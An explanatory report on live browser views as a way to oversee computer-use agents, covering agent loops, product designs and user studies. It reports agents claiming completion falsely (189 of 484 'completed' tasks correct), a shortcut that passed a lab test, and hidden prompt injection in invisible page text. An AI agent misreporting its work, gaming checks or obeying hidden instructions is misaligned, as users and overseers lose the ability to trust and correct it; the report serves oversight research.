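# Live browser views as a way to oversee computer-use agents

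## What is a live browser view, and what does overseeing an agent require?

A live browser view, or live view, shows the web browser that an AI agent is operating. It updates while the agent works, so the person who gave the agent its task can watch the agent click, type and scroll. This kind of agent, called a computer-use agent, carries out tasks by operating software through its screen, much as a person would. People use computer-use agents to fill in forms, compare flights, book appointments and order groceries.

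Companies present the ability to watch and interrupt an agent as a safeguard. When OpenAI added an agent to ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because they could interrupt the agent, take over its browser or stop the task. Passi and Singh (2026) quote and dispute that promise in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society. They argue that merely having a place in the process doesn't mean a person is supervising the agent. Whether the promise holds for a live view depends first on what the view shows and when, and both depend on how the agent works.

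### The observe-act loop

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes how Operator, the company's first browser agent, works. Software adds a screenshot of the browser to the model's input. The model reasons about the next step using current and earlier screenshots and its past actions, then issues an action such as a click, a scroll or typing. The cycle repeats with a new screenshot until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

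The model operates the browser through an ordinary program, which developers call a harness. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a developer guide from earlier in 2026, describes the process. The harness sends the task to the model, which returns a list of actions. The harness executes them in order, captures the updated screen and sends it back to the model, repeating this until the model returns no more actions.

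*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that some agents receive structured text instead of screenshots, such as the browser's internal outline of a page with its buttons, links and fields, and that some receive both. Agents also differ in how they act. Some click at a pair of screen coordinates, while others name the button to click and the browser finds it.

Since 2025, agents have come to check the screen less often. In the preview version of OpenAI's tool, the model requested one action per turn, so a screenshot followed every click. Later versions allow several actions between screenshots. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI now recommends that the model write short scripts, which can contain loops and conditions, and check the screen after each small group of actions. A viewer therefore can't assume that the agent checks the screen after every click.

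### One pizza, step by step

Suppose someone asks an agent to order a large margherita from a local pizzeria, delivered to their home, for no more than €20. The harness opens the pizzeria's site and captures the first screenshot. The user sees the same home page in the live view. The page stays still for the next few seconds while the model works out its next step, and the user sees nothing else unless the product prints a description of that step beside the picture. Then the agent clicks "Menu" and a list of pizzas appears.

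The model returns three actions at once after receiving the new screenshot. It opens the margherita, chooses "large", and adds it to the basket. These actions happen quickly in the live view, so the user may notice only the final basket. If the click on "large" missed, the only sign is the word "medium" in small type beside the price. The agent may or may not notice it in the next screenshot.

At checkout, the site fills in the address of the user's old office from an earlier order. The user can see this if the address is in the visible part of the page. The agent then types the user's phone number. OpenAI's developer guides count contact details as sensitive data, and they treat typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it. By that definition, the number has already been transmitted by the time the user sees it on the screen and objects.

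The agent may hand the browser over to the user to enter the card details (a takeover), and it may ask for approval before the last click (a confirmation prompt). The site then shows an order page, and the agent reports that the pizza is on its way. The wrong address was on the screen for some seconds, but the agent's message may not include it.

### Where the browser runs and how its picture travels

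OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described an agent with its own remote browser, which the user could take over at any time. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a similar current product, whose browser runs on a separate computer in the cloud and keeps its own cookies and sign-ins. It can keep running after the user closes their laptop or turns off their phone. People can watch such a browser only if its picture is sent to them over the network.

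A local browser needs no such stream, since the page is on the user's own machine. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes two local arrangements. The app contains a browser in which the user can follow and annotate the page, and an extension lets the agent work in the user's own Chrome profile, with its open tabs and signed-in accounts. The need for a stream depends on where the browser runs, which may not be where the agent runs. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a session that runs in the cloud but operates a browser in the desktop app, so the app has to stay open.

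The simplest way to send a remote picture is as a series of separate images, and Chrome has a screencast command that does this. The reference page *Class StartScreencastCommandSettings* for Selenium, a widely used browser-automation toolkit, lists a setting for the image compression format and another that sends only every n-th frame. If n is 10, the viewer receives one frame in ten.

The alternative is continuous video. AWS's *Live View* documents the version that Amazon's cloud-computing business sells to developers. Each browser session starts its own streaming server. The developer's program generates a signed web address that expires, and a component in the user's web page connects to that address, then decodes and displays the video. The developer must also give the component the width and height of the remote browser. If the dimensions do not match, the component adds black bars or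 crops the picture, which could hide information such as an order total.

By either route, the user and the agent see separate copies of the page, and these copies come to differ. The agent works from a still image or page description captured at one moment, then spends seconds or longer deciding what to do, during which the page can change. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes home page, where an advertisement can load over the article link after the agent has captured the page, so that the planned click lands on the advertisement. A person watching video could see the advertisement arrive while the agent was still reasoning about a page without it. With a slow connection or skipped frames, the user instead falls behind the agent and sees a click only after it has happened.

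What the user sees and what the agent receives can also differ by design. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, which covers a product the company has since withdrawn, the agent captured no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. This kept passwords out of the agent's record, but it meant the user saw pages that the agent never received. Developers have to allow for the page changing even after a person has approved a step. The sample code in OpenAI's current guide checks again, immediately before an approved click, that the button is still under the pointer.

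### Four things a person can inspect

The live view is easy to confuse with three other sources of information about an agent's work: the action trace, the replay and the finished result. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name. The right half of its interface is the live view, which shows the browser under the agent's control. The left half shows the action trace, a record of what the agent did, as text updates on each step that a person can read during the run or afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people using the same interface, describes an icon beside each action that opens its screenshot.

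A replay is a recording of a session that can be played back later. In Amazon's product, a running session offers real-time video, with controls for taking over the browser and releasing it. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* describes a player for sessions that have ended, with a timeline, a list of visited pages, and logs of actions and network traffic. A replay is easier to study than the live view because the viewer can pause and rewind it, but it comes too late to stop the agent. A service can also offer a live view without keeping a replay. Browserbase, a company that hosts remote browsers, lets customers turn recording off, in which case the live view still works during the session but no video is saved.

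The finished result is whatever the agent hands over at the end, such as an answer, a file, a completed order or a summary. *Watch and steer sessions*, documentation from another agent developer, H Company, warns that a session can end as "completed" without having done what the user asked. The agent therefore adds its own verdict, such as "success" or "partial", but the documentation cautions that nobody has verified it. Checking the pizza order properly means opening it on the pizzeria's site and reading the address.

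| | When a person can use it | What it shows of the wrong address | Can it still prevent the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live view | While the agent works | The checkout page, for as long as it stays on the screen | Yes, if the viewer reacts in time |
| Action trace | During the run and after it | Perhaps a line such as "continued with saved address" | Only during the run |
| Replay | After the run | The checkout page, for as long as the viewer likes | No |
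| Finished result | At the end | Perhaps nothing beyond "order placed" | No, though the user may manage to cancel |

An agent can reach a correct result through a faulty procedure. Passi and Singh report a case from a computational biology laboratory, where researchers asked an agent to compare the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. Because that fly happened to be close to average, the numbers fell within tolerance and the answer passed the test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps, which is laborious work. Passi and Singh also cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Even with a complete trace, a user may have no practical way to read it, especially while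 the agent is running.

### Watching and overseeing

Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, define human oversight as monitoring an AI-supported task and intervening in it, typically while it runs, in order to reduce its risks sufficiently. Watching covers the first half of that definition at most. Passi and Singh divide the work more finely, into four components:

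- **Knowledge** of the system's abilities, limits and typical failures. The pizza customer needs to know that agents tend to accept whatever a form already contains, or will have no reason to look at the address.
- **Observation** of what the system does, including intermediate steps and assumptions as well as the output. The address has to be visible, and the customer has to be looking.
- **Control** over how the system works, for instance through limits on the sites it may visit or a rule that it must ask before paying.
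- **Timely intervention**, which means pausing, redirecting or stopping the agent, or undoing its work, before an error grows. Here that means before the agent places the order.

The fourth component depends on the other three. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Passi and Singh think developers add buttons and prompts because they are easy to build, and neglect the harder job of making an agent's work understandable. Their evidence comes from fieldwork with scientists who test coding agents and mostly examine the runs afterwards, so it does not measure how well people oversee an agent through a live view. The four components are still hard to fault as conditions for oversight, and Langer and colleagues propose a similar list. It includes "epistemic access", which covers knowledge and observation, and "causal power", which corresponds to control. It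 also includes two conditions about the person: self-control and fitting intentions. A hungry customer who wants the order finished may have epistemic access and causal power but lack self-control or fitting intentions.

A live view helps the customer observe the agent, but it does not add to their knowledge of how agents fail, and the control that comes with it varies. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the agent asked the reviewer to take over the browser, but the reviewer could not because the interface had frozen. Controls that work can also be delayed. On H Company's platform, a user's message takes effect at the agent's next step, so a correction sent in the middle of a step may come after the click it was meant to prevent.

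People can also oversee an agent without watching it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with agents, found that the developers began overseeing an agent before they typed a prompt, by restricting what it could do. They then revised its plan and reviewed the work at the end. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls for explicit means to inspect, stop or redirect an agent, including a preview of the plan and a checkpoint before irreversible steps. A customer who sets the €20 limit, requires approval of the final order with the address displayed, and then stops watching has arguably overseen the agent more than one who watches every frame without knowing what to look for.

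The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and organisations that use them must assign it to people with the competence, training and authority for the job. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out at the seminar that the Act places no such duty on people who use an AI system privately. Someone who watches an agent order dinner has no training or instructions, and is probably doing something else at the same time.

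## Which products show people the agent's screen?

Products differ in whether they show people the agent's browser. OpenAI alone has tried several arrangements in under two years. Operator and ChatGPT agent worked in remote browsers that the user could take over, while the Atlas browser let the agent work in the user's own window. OpenAI has withdrawn all three and now directs people to ChatGPT Work, which has a remote browser, where the user follows the agent's progress in a chat, and a local browser, where the user sees the page itself.

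### Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas

OpenAI released Operator to US subscribers of its Pro plan on 23 January 2025. OpenAI did not describe the screen layout in the launch post, but two features make sense only if the user could see the remote browser. The user could take control at any point, and watch mode required close supervision on sensitive sites such as email. From the start, users could also run several tasks at once in separate conversations, so they could have more browsers running than they could watch. OpenAI's example was ordering an enamel mug on Etsy while booking a campsite on Hipcamp.

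On 17 July 2025, OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the agent had a virtual computer with a visual browser, a text-only browser, a terminal for typed commands and direct connections to other software, so only part of its work involved web pages on a screen. The agent narrated its actions on screen for the user.

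The AI Agent Index, an independent catalogue hosted at MIT, describes two displays that the user could switch between. The activity view listed the agent's reasoning and actions. The desktop view showed "abstracted representations" of its windows, which suggests a simplified picture of the screen. People could therefore follow a task by reading the activity view, without looking at a web page.

OpenAI also designed ChatGPT agent for people who were doing something else while it worked. The user could ask for a progress summary, stop a slow task and keep the partial results, or set a finished task to repeat every week. The phone app sent a notification when the agent was done.

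Atlas, which OpenAI launched for Mac computers on 21 October 2025, was a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its agent mode opened tabs and clicked in the user's own window, so it needed no remote picture. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), a shop's page fills the left of the window while ChatGPT, on the right, explains which beach supplies it is choosing. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* also describes the agent working in the current browsing session and reporting back in the side panel. A user who stayed on the tab saw the page without opening anything. On some sensitive sites, such as banking sites, the agent paused to make sure the user was watching.

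Atlas tasks were also short enough to watch from start to finish. In Ars Technica's earlier tests, automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes, according to its article *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). The reviewers considered this a fault because it ruled out long or complex jobs.

The three products ended at different times, and OpenAI has given a precise date for only one of them:

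- **Operator.** In July 2025 OpenAI announced that it would close the separate site within weeks. OpenAI now states on its help page for ChatGPT agent that people can no longer reach the site.
- **Atlas.** OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced its end on 9 July 2026 and set 9 August as the day it would stop working. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it has gone.
- **ChatGPT agent.** The help page opens by declaring the agent unavailable, without a date. Further down, leftover text still lists the plans that include it and their monthly limits.

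Some subscribers seem to have lost ChatGPT agent before they heard that it was ending. In the OpenAI user forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, Bradleycooper reported that the agent option had vanished from the menu. A support representative replied that its availability was under investigation and suggested typing "@agent" instead. Another subscriber wrote that it had been missing from every device for more than a month. The posts are undated, so they don't show when OpenAI switched the agent off.

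### ChatGPT Work and the cloud browser

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that can work on a project for hours, browse the web, use the user's files and apps, and produce documents, spreadsheets and slides. In one example, without the user present, the agent checks websites and dashboards every morning and sends a report summarising what has changed.

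On the web and on phones, ChatGPT Work uses what OpenAI now calls the cloud browser. At first, it could do less than ChatGPT agent had. One subscriber in the same forum thread found that it could open LinkedIn but could not continue once the site required a login. Another logged in by hand in the cloud browser, but the agent still refused to continue. OpenAI began to address this on 25 August 2026, when it let ChatGPT Work complete tasks on some signed-in websites for Plus and Pro subscribers. In the announcement, OpenAI invited people to "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working".

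The help page for the cloud browser likewise puts the conversation first. OpenAI tells users to follow progress there and does not describe a view of the browser that opens by default. The page comes to the user's attention at particular moments:

- When a site requires a login, ChatGPT displays the web address and a preview of the sign-in form. The user can inspect the live website before entering a password.
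- When the agent gets stuck, it asks the user to take over the browser.
- At any other time, the user can ask to take over and receives a link that opens the browser.

OpenAI also advises users to check screenshots and to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site, so users evidently see some of what is on the agent's screen. But someone who wants to watch the whole task has to go to the browser. In the pizza example from the previous section, the customer might read in the chat that the agent had reached the checkout, while the old office address was on a page they had not opened.

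Permission requests partly replace the watching that users did in earlier products. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT judge each address and ask only when one seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI discourages. ChatGPT asks separately in the chat before a booking, a payment or another step that is hard to reverse. The agent needs no input from the user between these requests, and the help page does not mention watch mode.

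OpenAI offers large customers a feed of records, called the Compliance API, which administrators can use to review agents' work across their organisation. For ChatGPT agent, the feed included conversations but not individual actions, such as the agent's use of its virtual computer. OpenAI says the feed for ChatGPT Work also includes actions, so administrators can review more of what an agent did, though from records rather than a live view.

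### The desktop app and picture-in-picture

The page is much easier to see on a desktop computer. OpenAI says of the ChatGPT app's built-in browser that "you and ChatGPT can see the same page". But the agent can move between several tabs during one task, so the tab on display may not be the one that matters.

The Chrome extension opens the chat beside the page, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. OpenAI brought the extension to Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi on 31 August 2026, but in Opera, ChatGPT can control the browser without a chat panel next to it. The guide also describes Computer Use, which lets ChatGPT operate other programs, such as a spreadsheet or a music player.

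When OpenAI released Computer Use for Codex on Windows in May 2026, the agent worked in the foreground and moved the pointer on the active desktop, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use*. It could not work in the background while the person used the same Windows session, so anyone at the computer saw it at work. In the July launch post, OpenAI described Computer Use as carrying out tasks in the background, which frees the person's screen but also hides the agent from view. OpenAI did not specify whether this applied to Windows.

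A picture-in-picture view could make up for that by showing the agent's screen in a small window that floats above whatever the person is doing. OpenAI's own announcements do not confirm that Computer Use gained such a view in July 2026. The launch post of 9 July mentions faster computer use and background work but no floating window, and neither that day's release notes nor the current guide mentions one. OpenAI could still have added the view and left it out of all three because it was a minor feature.

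OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe a different kind of floating display. Since 11 September, people have been able to check a task's progress from small controls on the desktop without opening the main window. The note on these controls does not mention the agent's screen.

### Google, Anthropic and Microsoft

Google moved its agent from a visible tab to the cloud even faster than OpenAI moved away from Operator. In December 2024 it announced Project Mariner, a research prototype built as a Chrome extension. Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the active tab, so the user could see the page but could not use that tab for anything else. In May 2025 Google moved Mariner to virtual machines in the cloud, where it could run up to ten tasks at once. Google then drew on this work for Gemini Agent, which it introduced in the Gemini app in November 2025, and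 for auto browse, which it added to Chrome in January 2026. Auto browse brought the agent back into the user's own browser, with Gemini in a side panel.

Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 and opened it to all paying users that December. The extension works in the user's own Chrome, with the conversation in a panel beside the page.

Microsoft released Magentic-UI as open-source software in May 2025. Its browser runs in a container, a sealed-off environment on the user's computer. The live view is central to the system, which the researchers built to study how people and agents work together. They still expected people to look away from it, so a list of sessions uses icons to show which tasks are running, which have finished and which need an answer.

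Google, Anthropic and Microsoft revise their products often, so their entries in the table describe the versions released on the dates shown.

| Product | Where the browser runs | What the user sees | If the user leaves | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Remote | A browser the user can take over | Not specified at launch | January 2025; withdrawn |
| ChatGPT agent | Remote virtual computer | Narration, with a choice of activity or desktop view | Phone notification at the end | July 2025; withdrawn |
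| Atlas agent mode | User's Mac | The page, with chat beside it | Pauses on some sensitive sites | October 2025; withdrawn August 2026 |
| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser | Remote | Progress in the chat; browser through a link | Continues until it needs the user | July 2026; current |
| ChatGPT Work, built-in browser | User's computer | The page itself, which the user can annotate | Depends on the user's computer | July 2026; current |
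| Project Mariner, first version | User's Chrome | The active tab | Works only in the active tab | December 2024 |
| Project Mariner, cloud version | Remote | Up to ten tasks | Continues in the background | May 2025 |
| Claude for Chrome | User's Chrome | The page, with a side panel | Depends on the user's computer | August 2025 |
| Magentic-UI | Container on the user's computer | Live view beside a text record | Icons flag tasks that need an answer | May 2025 |

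### From watching to approving

OpenAI's Operator asked users to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. Because users had to step in so often, it made sense to keep the browser in front of them. OpenAI has since removed some of the need to step in. A login in the cloud browser now lasts until the site's session expires, so users don't have to log in again for every task.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced its newest agents, "dots", which are always on. Each has a cloud computer, works between conversations and brings back results for the user to review. Since late October some US subscribers have been able to exchange text messages with their dot. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, before a dot buys something the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the selected card, then authorises the payment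 with a face or fingerprint scan.

For the pizza order, that review could reveal a medium pizza instead of a large one, or a total above €20. OpenAI does not include the delivery address in its list of details. Someone who only approves the payment sees only what OpenAI chooses to display, so they might miss an address they could have seen by watching the checkout page.

Some products still offer a live view. OpenAI's built-in browser gives the user a fuller view of the page than its cloud browser does, and Google moved to the cloud but then returned to the user's own Chrome. Designers now seem to treat the live view as part of working alongside an agent. People who hand over a task and leave get messages and requests for approval, and can open the browser if there is a problem.

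## What does the live view leave out?

Someone who opens an agent's browser to look into a problem sees only the part of one page that fits in one window. The agent may be working in another program, reading text further down the page, or choosing between options the viewer doesn't know about. The action trace supplies some of this missing information, but it is also incomplete and contains errors.

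### Work outside the visible browser

ChatGPT agent could switch tools during a task. In an example from OpenAI, it downloads a file from the web, changes it by running a command in the terminal and opens the result in its visual browser. It could also fetch calendar entries through a direct connection, without opening a calendar. A person watching only the browser would have seen the changed file but not the command that changed it, and would have seen no sign that the agent had read the calendar.

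ChatGPT Work also chooses between connected apps and the cloud browser, and OpenAI advises users to prefer an app when it supports the task directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, analysed 221 Reddit posts about agents and interviewed 14 people who had used them. Some of the posters argued that direct connections to software are faster, more accurate and more secure than operating a web page. Direct connections involve fewer clicks that could go wrong, but they also leave less for a person to watch in the browser.

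Agents can also do things inside the browser that don't change how the page looks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) lists 21 tools that let agents use Playwright, a browser-automation program. Most do what a person would do, such as clicking or going back a page, but others allow the agent to inspect the page's network traffic, read its error messages or run code. OpenAI's Chrome extension may request access to the user's browsing history, bookmarks and downloads. According to OpenAI, the agent asks each time before using the history, so the user learns of that step from the request rather than the live view.

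A newer feature, site tools, replaces some of the clicking with functions that a website offers and the agent calls directly, for instance to search a catalogue or update a shopping cart. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes the feature, which works only in the app's built-in browser and relies on a proposed web standard called WebMCP. OpenAI warns that a site tool may offer functions that are not otherwise on the page.

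Google is testing WebMCP in Chrome and tells developers that WebMCP tools run visibly on the page, so that users can trust the outcome (Google, 2026). How much a viewer sees will still depend on how each site builds its tools. Google (2026) distinguishes, in its naming advice, between a tool that creates a calendar event immediately and one that opens a form for creating it. A viewer can read the form before the event is created. With the immediate tool, the viewer sees the event only once it is in the calendar, because Google advises developers to update the page after the function has finished.

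A tool's name may not make clear what the tool does. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, gives the example of a shop's "finalizeCart" tool, whose name could mean reviewing the cart or completing the purchase.

For site tools, the activity trace is better evidence of what ChatGPT did than the live view. An arrow in the address bar turns blue while ChatGPT is using a site tool, the conversation lists the activity in order, and the user can open a list of recently used tools. ChatGPT also asks for confirmation before sensitive steps such as purchases and deletions, whether it clicks or calls a tool. OpenAI's examples of these steps don't include changes to a cart, so a tool call might add an extra item without a visible click or a confirmation prompt.

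### Outside the frame

Even when all the work happens on web pages, the viewer sees only part of it. ChatGPT agent's screenshots covered the window where the task was active, according to OpenAI, so a background tab would have been missing from them too.

Even within a single tab, the live view may not show the part of a long page that the agent is using. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) explains that an agent working from screenshots may need to scroll down to a button before choosing it, which lets the viewer see the button too. An agent working from the page's underlying data may find the button without scrolling, so the viewer may not see it.

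Many agents get this data from the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how an agent receives each item on the page with its role, label and description. OpenAI encouraged website owners to add such labels because Atlas used them to interpret pages.

Most of these labels are harmless, such as the name of an icon that a sighted person recognises anyway. But whoever writes a page can also include instructions for the agent in text that people never see. This is a form of prompt injection, which uses text in a page or message to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it warned that attackers could hide such text in invisible elements or metadata. The page would look normal in the live view, so the viewer might notice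 nothing until the agent did something odd.

Page data can also lack things that are plain in the picture. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of interface data behind computer-use agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none, and 73% of such input controls had none. Some of these elements have other text that a screen reader can announce, so the agent sometimes still has text to use. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of computer-use agents, relies mainly on screenshots because interface data varies too much between operating systems. When an agent receives both page data and screenshots, a viewer can't tell from the picture alone what it has read.

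### A subscription below the visible area

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy one bag of coffee beans for no more than €15. The product page shows the beans, a price of €14 and an "Add to basket" button. Further down the page, off screen, the shop has already ticked a box for monthly delivery. A preselected extra like this is a dark pattern, an interface design that steers people into choices they did not intend.

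If the agent clicks the button without scrolling, the live view never shows the box. The customer could watch every second and see what looks like an ordinary purchase. They might notice at the checkout, if the order summary includes "every month" and that part of the page is on the screen. In a browser on their own computer, the customer could scroll down and look.

The subscription could show up earliest in the page data, which may list a ticked checkbox and its label before the agent clicks anything. This works only if the shop has labelled the box properly and the agent's software includes the parts of the page that are off the screen. An agent that works only from screenshots never receives this data. Even when the agent does receive it, the customer sees only the picture and depends on the agent to untick the box or mention it.

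A simple trace would include a line such as "clicked Add to basket", which is accurate but wouldn't help the customer. The screenshots beside it would show the same top part of the page. A fuller trace could include the page data, where the customer could find the ticked box if they knew to look for it. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) recorded traces of this kind while studying blind people using an agent on their computers. For each task, they saved the outline of the interface along with the screenshots, the model's responses and its actions.

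The customer may first read about the subscription on the receipt, perhaps as a date for the next delivery. If the receipt lists only the €14 paid today, they may not find out until the second bag arrives. They can still cancel later deliveries, but they will already have bought something they didn't ask for.

### Changes too quick to follow

When an agent carries out several actions between screenshots, the page can pass through states that neither the agent nor the user has time to examine. If the agent opens a menu, selects an option and closes the menu in one batch, the next screenshot shows a closed menu. Continuous video might show the open menu for a fraction of a second.

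The scripts that OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra are even harder to follow. A script could select the next available appointment if the preferred one is full, and the viewer would see the selected time but not the rule behind it. OpenAI also describes scripts that operate a page through its underlying structure. A form field might then change without the pointer moving, which makes the change easier to miss.

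The live view is sometimes the better record of a quick change. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed described buttons that appear for only a few seconds. A person could click them in time, but the agent needed about five seconds to respond. A warning that disappears as quickly may show up in continuous video but not in the agent's screenshots or in a trace built from them.

### Why did the agent click that?

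A viewer who sees every click still has to guess the agent's reasons. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant who asked an agent to buy the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours tied for the lowest price, and the agent chose one without mentioning the others, some of which had better ratings.

Peng and colleagues came across this in a one-week field study with four blind or low-vision people, who used an open-source agent for everyday web tasks. The agent reported 484 tasks as completed, but only 189 of them were correct. Of the others, 182 involved a preference that the user had not specified:

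- In 107 tasks, the instructions left out something important, so fields stayed empty or kept their default values. Someone might name two airports, for example, without giving a travel date.
- In 75 tasks, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one.

Follow-up interviews showed that in 95% of the cases where the agent acted without asking about a choice, participants had never realised they had more than one valid option.

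A sighted viewer would probably have done better, since some of the other flavours may have been on the screen. But they would have had to notice them, and they still couldn't have told whether the agent had compared the flavours or taken the first in the list. A click on a product looks the same whether the agent chose it for its price, for its position on the page or because it had forgotten part of the request. In the study by Kodandaram and colleagues, agents asked to set custom margins in Word sometimes chose the standard "Normal" or "Narrow" setting instead, which would have looked deliberate to anyone who hadn't read the request closely.

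Knowing the alternatives can change what people choose. Peng and colleagues built Morae, an agent that pauses when a request is ambiguous and lists the options. Ten blind or low-vision people tried both Morae and Operator. On average, they made about four choices that matched their preferences with Morae and about three with Operator, though tasks took longer with Morae (129 seconds versus 87). With a live view alone, the viewer sees only the products the agent scrolls past, in the order the shop displays them, and gets no list of options to compare.

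The trace may include a reason for an action, such as "chose the lowest price", which the live view doesn't show. But the agent wrote that reason, and agents' accounts of their own work are sometimes wrong.

### When the picture corrects the text

The 484 "completed" tasks in the field study also included 113 plain failures, where the agent had not done what it reported. In one, it added the "cheapest" item to the cart without sorting the results by price, which a sighted person watching the page could have seen.

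Kodandaram and colleagues report a similar error in Word, where the agent wrongly stated that there was no option for custom margins. A person who saw the right menu could have corrected it at once. When another participant asked to save a document as a PDF, the agent selected the format but never clicked the final "Save" button. Someone looking at the screen would have seen that the export was unfinished. In Excel, an agent kept creating new sheets because it did not detect that it had finished, and the extra tabs would have been hard to miss.

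Some of the Reddit posts that Zhang and colleagues collected describe mistakes that users might have caught by glancing at a form. One user wanted flights on the 19th and 26th, and the agent selected the 18th and 27th. Another reported that an agent had ordered two items without telling them.

A mismatch between the agent's text and the live view can be harmless. One Reddit user complained that an agent announced a click at the coordinates (637, 20) but moved to (1274, 40). Both numbers are exactly double, so the agent may have worked from a screenshot at half the screen's width and height. The viewer would do better to check whether the right button responded.

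All these corrections required the relevant part of the page to be visible and someone to be looking at it. They also involved older agents. The main model in the Word and Excel study was GPT-5, which completed 52.5% of the participants' commands. Newer models may make such mistakes less often.

### Blind users and the live view

Blind users may have more to gain from computer-use agents than most people, because many websites work poorly with screen readers. But a screen reader can't find text or buttons in a streamed picture of a browser. Peng and colleagues note that agents generally assume the user can see what the agent is doing. Operator showed its browser as a live stream with text updates beside it. Participants found Operator easy to instruct, but they struggled to check the result themselves because their screen readers couldn't access the remote page.

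The participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each agent kept them aware of the results. Operator averaged 4.6 and Morae 6.4. The open-source agent from the field study averaged only 2.6, even though it ran in the user's own browser and listed its steps as text. So a local page and a written log are not enough if the log is unclear about whether a step worked. Morae adds sounds for clicks, typing, questions and successful steps. At the end, the user can also ask a second AI model to check the screen, so the picture is still useful when a model looks at it for the user.

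A browser on the user's own computer at least gives a screen reader a real page to read, if the browser itself is accessible. Atlas apparently wasn't, since Double Tap's podcast episode *ChatGPT Atlas Accessibility* gave it 1 out of 10 for screen-reader access, citing unlabelled buttons among other faults. Stephen (2025), a screen-reader user, wrote on the AppleVis forum that ChatGPT agent was as accessible as an ordinary ChatGPT window. That suggests the conversation was readable, but the picture of the browser may not have been.

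Developers could also turn the picture back into text. *HIDAgent* (2026) describes a prototype that repeatedly captures a device's screen, identifies the buttons and text in the image, and uses them to build a web page that works with a screen reader. Clicks and typing on this page are sent to the device. The page may sometimes be out of date, so a blind user could be reading a checkout page that the agent has already left.

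The eight blind participants in the study by Kodandaram and colleagues spent three weeks using an interface that let them follow and review the agent's actions with a screen reader. Beyond an account of each click, they asked for explanations of where they were, what options they had and what the agent planned to do, and one wanted the agent to ask "before clicking something important". Sighted users would need much of this information too, since the live view doesn't show the agent's plan or the options it passed over.

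## How often do people watch?

No company appears to have published figures on how long users keep an agent's live view open, how often they look at it, or how often they step in because of something they saw there. OpenAI could probably collect some of this data for its cloud browser, since its servers send the view to users, but its help page doesn't include any. The available figures come from small studies and one company's records of its coding agent, and they measure several different things.

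### Tabs, windows, eyes and interruptions

If the customer from the pizza example opens the live view and then goes to lay the table, a log of open tabs would still count the whole order as watched.

Window focus is a stricter measure. The focused window is the one that receives a person's typing and clicks, and a program can record each time it changes. But this record would count the customer as watching if they left the live view in focus while reading a message on their phone. It would also miss them glancing at the checkout page on one monitor while writing an email on another.

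In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) logged which browser tab people were using while they waited for an agent to build a web tool or make a video. Such logs can overstate how much people watch the agent. One participant stayed on the agent's tab but picked up a phone, so that the agent would remain visible. In half of the sessions, participants also had a second assistant, Sidecar, in the same tab. They spent 13% of their waiting time on other tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. This difference doesn't show that they watched the agent more with Sidecar, because time spent chatting with Sidecar counted as time on the agent's tab.

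An eye tracker would come closer, since it estimates where on the screen a person is looking. It could show that the customer looked at the delivery address, but not that the customer noticed it was wrong.

Interventions, such as pausing the agent or taking over its browser, are easy to log but are a poor measure of how often people watch. They are rare when all goes well, so someone who watches an entire order may intervene no more than someone who never looks. A person who does intervene may be responding to a notification without having looked at the live view.

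### Twelve people, three tasks at once

The most detailed account of people with a live view in front of them is the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*; the other two tested ways of summarising an agent's work. Researchers invited 12 employees of a large technology firm to use Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that places a live browser beside a text record. All of them knew about agents, but none had used this one. After a demonstration and a practice task, they ran three tasks at the same time:

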